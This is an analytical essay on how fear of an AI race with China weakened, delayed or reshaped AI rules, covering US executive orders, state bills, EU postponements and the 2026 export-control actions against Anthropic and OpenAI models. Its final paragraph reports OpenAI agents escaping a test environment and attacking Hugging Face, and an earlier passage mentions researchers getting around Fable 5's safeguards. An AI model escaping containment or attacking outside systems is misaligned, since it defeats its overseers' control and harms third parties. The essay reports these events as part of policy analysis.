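In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment from December 2025 in which they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented AI policies. They varied at random whether each policy put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose policies that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences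 for safety. Respondents in China also favored safety, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Respondents in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were less keen on international rules than those in the other five countries. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. That is plausible, but the experiment varied the policies and never told respondents that AI was a race, so it can't show whether hearing this would change their answers.

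No published experiment appears to have randomised race framing and measured its effect on support for regulating or licensing AI. One would be fairly easy to run. All participants could read about a 30-day review in which officials can refuse a model. A third would read nothing about China, a third would read that Chinese developers would not have to wait for American officials, and a third would read that and also that China reviews chatbots before their public launch. If baseline support were 65 percent, reliably detecting a five-point drop would take about 1,500 people in each group, or 4,400 to 4,500 in all, which is not many more than Pew surveyed in June.

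Even a large experiment could not easily measure the full effect of the race argument, because Americans have been hearing about an AI race with China since 2017. Participants who read nothing about China would still have that idea in mind, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more reminder, which may be much smaller than the effect of hearing the argument for the first time.

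## How fear of falling behind weakens, delays or blocks rules

Experiments can show how the race argument affects opinions, but comparing drafts with final texts and checking who asked for each change helps show how it affects rules. Such a comparison is possible for the American order of June 2026 on pre-release review, the fight over American state laws, and the European Union's postponement of part of its AI Act. Hardly any of the rules involved were licences in the strict sense, but their opponents used the same argument that people use against licensing.

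### Four effects and how to recognise them

Fear of falling behind can lead a government to decide against adopting a rule, make it voluntary or shorter, postpone it, or replace it with a weaker one. Governments also do these things for ordinary reasons, because rules cost money, some politicians dislike regulation on principle, and companies lobby against rules that would hurt them. An official's stated reason, like a senator's speech about China, therefore doesn't establish that fear of falling behind was the cause.

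| Effect | Evidence that competition was the cause | Evidence of another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopted | The same officials accept a similar rule if it also binds rivals or takes no time | They oppose such rules even in fields with no foreign rival, or object mainly to the expense |
| Made voluntary or shorter | The changes cut waiting time and leave other duties alone | The changes cut paperwork, or remove the government's role altogether |
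| Postponed | The delay covers products in which rivals threaten to pull ahead | The delay covers duties that nobody is ready to carry out |
| Replaced by a weaker rule | The new rule drops whatever slows frontier developers | The new rule drops provisions that offend one party, or only makes differing rules uniform |

The influence of lobbying is harder to separate from that of competition, because a lobbyist can argue that rules will make the country fall behind and an official can believe it. One clue is whether the companies got everything they wanted or only what a concern about speed would justify.

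### The order that Trump first refused to sign

The White House planned a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, with leaders of the big AI companies present. It called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). President Trump said that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead" (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

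Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The press has described only Sacks's argument in detail. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, he argued that federal review could slow companies down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Yet *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and had indicated that he would not oppose it.

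There were other explanations. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Some reports said he was unhappy because several chief executives were sending deputies. The Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury were also quarrelling over who should test the models.

The leaked draft is almost identical to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed without a ceremony on 2 June.

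| | Draft of May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| What comes after that access | Release to "other trusted partners" | The same |
| Participation | Voluntary | The same |
| Models covered | Those that the director of the National Security Agency designates, using classified tests of cyber capability | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | The draft disclaims it | The same, word for word |
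| Commerce Department's part in the consultations | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary, acting through the head of the institute |

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, also found only two notable differences: the length of access and the addition of the commerce secretary to the consultations. It adds that some in the industry had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

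Some press accounts overstate the retreat. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the earlier draft as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing, but the draft was voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured a voluntary framework, and that he and the White House economic official Ryan Baasch pushed for the clause against licensing. They may well have won those points in earlier negotiations, but the cancellation cannot have produced them, because both were already in the text Trump declined to sign.

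### What the 30 days come before

Under the order signed by the White House, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Public release normally comes later still, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. News reports, including *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), commonly say instead that the government may examine a model for up to a month before its public release.

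An estimate that counts only the government's 30 days understates how long the public could wait for a model. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and gives the government the full 30 days. If partners then get the model on 1 October and have it for three weeks, the public gets it on 22 October, 51 days after it was finished. Under the May draft, the wait could have been 111 days, until 21 December. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, those waits correspond to about 2.0 and 4.3 points of progress, compared with an American lead of 5.2 points in July.

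It may also overstate the loss, because developers already test their own models before release, and Anthropic had given selected partners early access to Mythos without any order requiring it. According to CyberScoop, Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. If a company needs a month for its own checks, a 30-day government review running at the same time adds no delay, while a 90-day review adds 60 days. Shortening the review to 14 days would not let that company release any sooner. The people who asked for 14 days must have expected some companies to be ready in less than a month, or had some other reason to keep the government's access short.

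### How much of the change China explains

A voluntary review can slow the country down only if developers agree to wait, so Sacks's argument depended on the prediction that the review would become de facto licensing. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic later that June suggests that the prediction was plausible, though the action relied on export controls rather than the new framework.

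Frazier and Rozenshtein draw the opposite conclusion from the same danger, calling the draft about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be. They argue that without it the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that vary from case to case. They accept that the 90 days put a company that takes part at a real disadvantage, because it releases its models later than one that doesn't. They also doubt that the government had enough testers, since companies had recently released six models in three months.

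Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order, according to Kahn, while Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly lobbied against it. Rivalry between companies doesn't explain this split very well. A company that stays out of a voluntary review gains time on those that take part, so the companies that were behind should have been happy to see the leaders volunteer. The leaders already shared models with the government and held back risky releases, so the order would have changed little for them. A company that was catching up may have worried more about what the government would expect of it later. This is a guess, since nobody has published what Musk or Zuckerberg said to the president.

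A simple dislike of regulation is also a poor explanation, since Trump signed nearly the same text 12 days later. He faced pressure to act, too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks of frontier models seriously, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked for compulsory testing. Under that pressure, the only substantial change Trump made was to the waiting time, as one would expect if he cared about speed. The industry got less than it wanted. Sean Cooksey of BGR says Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed".

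The race argument therefore probably explains most of the cut from 90 days to 30. Last-minute lobbying better explains why the ceremony collapsed that morning, because the American lead over China had not changed since the briefings earlier that week. Neither the race argument nor the lobbying explains why the order was voluntary.

The best clue to whether fear of falling behind blocked licensing comes from a week or so earlier. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the FDA's approval of drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him in a social media post, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". She was objecting to the government choosing between companies, which would apply even if China had no AI industry. One post is thin evidence, and Wiles may have had China in mind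 as well. Still, this was the only time in these negotiations that a senior official openly proposed a real licence, and the public reason for dropping it was not competition with China.

### The governors' decisions

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Musk supported. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. In New York, legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislators weaken it.

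| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first breach | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

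None of these bills required developers to get a licence. The ban on unreasonably risky releases came closest, but developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state would have had to go to court to stop a release. For a model whose computation cost $1 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

Opponents of SB 1047 talked a lot about China, but Newsom's veto message never mentioned it. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, and did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI had warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, so Newsom may have worried more about competition from other states than from China.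 Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices, which would have removed most of the benefit of leaving.

The timing is also evidence against fear of China as the reason for the veto. Between the veto and the signing of SB 53, DeepSeek released R1 and the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank sharply. If Newsom had vetoed the first bill out of fear of China, he should have been even more reluctant to sign one a year later. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 required much less. But it suggests that the bill's content and the objections of domestic companies mattered more to him than the race with China.

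Hochul gave a different reason for following SB 53, saying the law would create a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. Industry lobbying probably also contributed. Companies had pressed for lighter duties, and New York could just as well have pursued a common benchmark by keeping its stricter version for California to copy later. Here too, the public explanation makes little or no mention of the race with China.

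### The campaign against state laws

Supporters of preemption, meaning federal law or policy that displaces state laws, have relied on the race argument much more openly. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Senator Cruz presented this as a way to beat China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed shortly before and even Cruz voted to remove the measure. Even so, Republicans making the argument had not won enough support in a Senate their own party controlled. Many Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium because they wanted to keep their states' powers.

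Trump then took up the cause. Without one federal standard, he wrote in a post that ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* quotes, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one put pressure on the states in other ways:

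- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, the money not needed for building networks. Agencies would also consider whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants.
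- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would look for ways to override state laws under their existing powers.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to displace conflicting state ones.

The order opens by stating that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy. It then objects that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. None of these objections is about a foreign rival, and every instruction in the order would still make sense without the sentences about the race.

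The executive order's choice of targets is odd for a document about winning a race with China. The only state law it names is Colorado's, on discrimination by AI systems. It doesn't mention SB 53, which regulates frontier developers. The order also directs the drafters of the federal law to leave most state rules on data centres and computing infrastructure in place. Those rules can limit how much computing power American companies have, which affects the race far more directly than a duty to publish a safety plan. The exemption may be political, since voters care about data centres near their homes, but it shows that the administration would accept somewhat slower AI development when the politics required it.

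The complaint about a patchwork of laws would be a good reason for uniform rules of any strictness, since one federal law as demanding as the strictest state law would end the patchwork. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard, so the administration also wanted lighter rules. Competition with China may be one reason, and the belief in deregulation found throughout the rest of the administration's policy may be another.

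### What has become of the preemption order

The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. One official said that such laws infected products with "woke DEI ideology", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Another said that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers. Only the first statement resembles the legal claim. A court cannot strike down a state law on the ground that China is close behind, so the race argument in the lawsuit was a message to the public.

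Other parts of the order moved slowly. The Commerce Department had not released its list of onerous laws, due on 11 March, when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* after the April intervention. In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law could override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no power to override such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

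Before any court had ruled, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI law on 14 May. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC says it removes important safety and testing requirements. This is the clearest case of a state replacing a stronger law with a weaker one during the federal campaign. But Polis had supported a federal moratorium as early as 2025, and Colorado schools and businesses had long complained about the cost of the original law. The lawsuits probably contributed, though Colorado might have rewritten the law without them.

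The pressure had less effect elsewhere. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a veto. In October the Justice Department merged its task force into a larger one that concentrates on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The larger task force takes over the open cases, so challenges to state laws can continue alongside its other work.

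The midterm elections have made the kind of preemption proposed in the order less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the leading House bill may now displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some Republicans in the states also want states to keep their powers. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a proposed three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Opponents of regulation usually cite the speed of AI, but Fiefia used it as a reason to let states act.

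Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued at the same debate that inconsistent rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. CCIA's best-known estimate is that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and it isn't clear that disclosure duties for a few frontier developers would slow adoption by hospitals or shops. CCIA's argument is about cost and doesn't depend on competition with China. Competition seems to have made the preemption fight urgent, but most of the dispute seems to have been about cost, ideology and states' powers.

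### France, Mistral and the original AI Act

In Europe, fear of falling behind is about the United States at least as much as China. This fear influenced the AI Act before it was finished. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, which include the systems behind chatbots. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), they wanted companies to regulate themselves so that European developers could have a voice "in the global race of AI". France itself had proposed extending the law to these models only 18 months earlier.

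In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared and France had gained a competitor in Mistral, a start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France turned against the rule when it had a company in the race, and it attacked the part that would affect that company. This fits the race explanation and lobbying by a well-connected company equally well, and the two are hard to tell apart when the company is a national champion. The argument against the rule failed, and the final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

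### What the European Union postponed

The second attempt to lighten the law succeeded, but it had a different target. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved them in June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June. They took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

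| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

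The delay covers the part of the AI Act that most resembles licensing. Providers of high-risk systems must show that these meet the law's requirements before selling them. Most providers may assess their own systems, but some products, including many medical devices, need a certificate from an outside body. The amendment also exempts more medium-sized companies from some paperwork, but it adds restrictions too, notably a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

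The package's stated goal was to make Europe more competitive while still protecting its citizens, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*. But the same article quotes the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who considers the delay inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 date. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives a similar reason, that the technical standards and support had to be in place before enforcement began. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports doubts about whether regulators were ready.

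The Commission's first proposal supports the practical explanation for the delay, that the standards were not ready. Under that proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun soon after the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they now get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. The original formula would have been enough if unready standards were the only reason for the delay, so the wish to relieve companies probably explains part of the change to fixed dates.

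Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has mainly bought itself time. This criticism is also evidence about motives, because a government convinced that the high-risk rules were making Europe lose would have reduced the duties themselves. A company that expects the same costs in December 2027 will hesitate over the same products today, though it can hope for another postponement.

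American pressure is another possible cause. The Trump administration lobbied against the implementation of the AI Act and threatened countermeasures against foreign digital rules that it considered unfair to American companies. Kraus lists this pressure, rivalry with China, industry lobbying and the growing success of AI among the reasons that democracies moved away from safety rules in 2025. We cannot measure how much each contributed to the omnibus. However, the European Union did not change the duties that American frontier developers care about most.

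### What stayed in place for frontier models

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law, confirms that the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, and the National Law Review warns against seeing it as a general pause. The rules already in force include the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

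A developer doesn't need the European Commission's consent before releasing a model, so this is not a licence, though the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The omnibus even strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, by giving it more of the responsibility for AI systems built on general-purpose models.

European lawmakers postponed rules for recruitment software and medical devices, where the immediate problems were missing standards and the cost to ordinary businesses. If fear of losing the frontier race had driven the amendments, lawmakers should have cut the duties on frontier models first, as France wanted in 2023. The decision was partly about competitiveness in the broad sense of cheaper compliance and faster use of AI across the economy, but the race to build the most powerful models explains very little of it.

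## How rivalry makes governments license AI for national security

The European Union kept its duties for developers of frontier models but never required them to get permission to release one. American leaders often say that licensing would make the US lose the AI race, yet the US government required licences for American models in both 2025 and 2026 to control foreign access to them.

An article in Lawfare argues that American policy rests on two mistaken assumptions: that the United States gains by keeping its best models for itself and denying them to rivals, and that it shouldn't regulate AI at home because China won't. A government that cares mainly about its lead can easily hold both, because a safety licence slows its own developers while a licence for foreign users slows the rival.

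The 133-day gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates the difference. Suppose again that each day of delay in Chinese access to an American model slows Chinese progress by half a day. A 30-day safety review that made everyone wait would have cut the gap to 118 days. If only foreigners had waited, the gap would have grown to 148 days. Delaying only foreigners works only if the developer can tell them from Americans, which was a problem in 2026.

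### The AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to the official summary in the Federal Register, BIS created exceptions for buyers in places that raised no national security or foreign policy concern. The rule also capped how many chips some countries could buy.

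This security licensing rule was public, and companies could comment on it. In its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave them 120 days to comply with most of the rule.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so hardly any of it ever applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the requirements and promised a replacement. The Commerce Department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", which is also the usual complaint about safety licensing. But it strengthened export controls on chips in the same announcement, so the administration still wanted to deny technology to rivals and disagreed with its predecessor about which licences would protect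 the American lead.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order that set up voluntary reviews and disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much that mattered.

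Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the restriction on foreigners. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. The government therefore lost the main competitive advantage of a security licence over a safety licence, which is the ability to block foreigners while Americans keep access.

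The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

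Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists the conditions from Lutnick's letter that Anthropic had to accept: the company would look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit for government records, states that BIS had lifted all its export controls on both models. Mythos 5 therefore stayed restricted under a private understanding after the legal requirement had ended. BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register but published nothing there about this one, so other developers could not learn from it what the government would expect of them.

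At the recent rate of progress, Epoch AI's index rises about 0.7 points in 19 days. That figure overstates the damage to Anthropic's research, since the order did not stop its American staff from working with the models. It also excludes the damage to customers' trust, which may have been greater.

### GPT-5.6 and permission without a law

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch, and Sam Altman called the change "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

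No statute, regulation or export order required the 12-day wait. The Center argues that OpenAI agreed to it because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's own explanation, quoted in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), was that the preview was a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The two explanations are compatible, because a company that expects refusal to delay its release by more than two weeks will find that agreeing is the fastest way to market.

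The episode also helps explain the action against Anthropic, which some observers saw as revenge. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein (2026) reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* on 15 June that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, but 11 days later the government was restricting one of OpenAI's models. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why it was treated much more harshly, with a recall at 90 minutes' notice while OpenAI got a staged launch, but it can't explain the whole policy.

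Neither company could have learned from the rules what the government would require. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the system as "de facto involuntary licensing" and argues that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they now needed.

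### The unpublished August framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to write a framework for reviewing models before release. They met the deadline, but the White House would not publish the framework. One official told reporters that the materials were unclassified, but that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of companies, and people in the industry worried that others would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

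Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report based on three sources. According to that report, the framework covers closed frontier models that could endanger national security and exempts open-source ones. The government keeps each model in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it during the 30-day review.

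The limit on employees could matter a great deal for competition, because if staff can't use a new model for research during its review, the review slows development as well as release. In the earlier example, a developer that stopped work for each 30-day review lost 3.5 points a year. The real loss would be smaller, since staff could still work with older models. The account of the limit is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the administration gave up some of the speed it had sought by shortening the review.

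Protect Democracy asked for the text in August and sued in September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on the ground that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, although officials had called it unclassified in August.
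- For the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final one.
- The other 28 records are messages, nearly all of them emails, that tell AI laboratories which trusted partners may use a model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The messages are the best public evidence that government approval became routine. They show that the government kept approving early users for almost three months, well after it had dealt with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They don't show that it ever refused a release, and outsiders don't know how often developers changed their plans to avoid a refusal.

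Secrecy also affects competition between companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only big companies have read the rules and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, about 100 organisations had early access to models by August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A bank with early access can repair its systems and build products before a competitor without it.

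### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something, with immediate effect. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the order badly because Commerce restricted foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use it feared. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

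Both provisions apply only to exports, which include sending controlled technology abroad and, under the "deemed export" rule, releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 only types a request and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been controlling.

| Possible object of control | Why it might be an export | Difficulty |
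|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself, and anyone who has them can run the model | They never leave Anthropic's servers, so only foreign employees who handle them would need a licence |
| Particular answers | An answer might contain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks | Commerce restricted the whole model and named no such item |
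| Any use of the model | Users could copy its abilities through distillation | Users never see the weights or the code |

Past practice counts against the broadest theory. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also draws a comparison with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the readable source code of a controlled program is a deemed export, but giving them the version that a computer runs is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly indirect way to copy a model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law, which suggests that many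 members thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible, while the essay calls treating a chat as a release a considerable stretch. These judgements are close, because the framework is plausible for model weights but weak for ordinary use, which is what the order stopped. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule out of concern for business in the United States. American AI companies rely on foreign researchers, so a rule that keeps those researchers away from their employer's best model could weaken the lead it is meant to protect.

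Other laws would not have worked much better. The Diffusion rule would have given the government a control category for weights, but the administration had abandoned it. The rule also would not have covered customers who use a model over the internet. The president's emergency sanctions power already supports limits on some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may make it harder to get a ruling.

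All of these laws are open to constitutional objections. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that AI developers and users keep their First Amendment rights, including the right to share and receive information. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licence for them include First Amendment protections.

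### Security and safety licensing side by side

The American practice of 2026 differs from a safety licence in procedure as well as purpose.

| | American security licensing in 2026 | A safety licence with published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Closed models with strong cyber abilities and, in June, users who were foreign nationals | Models that could cause serious accidents, misuse or loss of control, whoever uses them |
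| Criteria | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | Thresholds and requirements that developers can read before training |
| Enforcement | Letters and private talks, with terms that vary by company | The same conditions and penalties for every developer |
| Appeal | No published procedure, so companies negotiate or sue | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |

The comparison is a little unfair because the left column describes what a government did, while the right column describes a design for a frontier-model safety licence that no country has adopted. An actual safety regulator might also negotiate in private or apply vague tests.

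Only the difference in scope follows from the aim of protecting national security. De Mooy points out that American export rules have published exact thresholds for decades, such as limits on encryption key length and computer performance, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The Diffusion rule was public too. Officials could likewise publish which AI abilities trigger a review and keep the tests classified so that developers and foreign spies can't study them.

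Competition with China gives officials some reason for secrecy, because a rival could learn from a list of covered abilities what Washington considers most useful. But competition is a poor reason to hide how long a review can last, who makes the decision or how to appeal. De Mooy proposes that a model be cleared when its review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. The June order mentions 30 days, but as far as outsiders know, neither it nor the framework defines when that period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends.

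Secrecy may also interfere with safety testing. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had Britain's AI Security Institute test the model's safeguards. The June order gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before anyone else gets it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a rule meant to protect the United States from foreign rivals would also delay tests by one of its closest allies.

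### What each kind of licence misses

A month after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Because the models were still in internal testing at an American company, a ban on foreign users would have made no difference, and a review that starts when a developer is ready to share a model would have come too late. Protect Democracy notes that outside evaluators cannot find out whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure.

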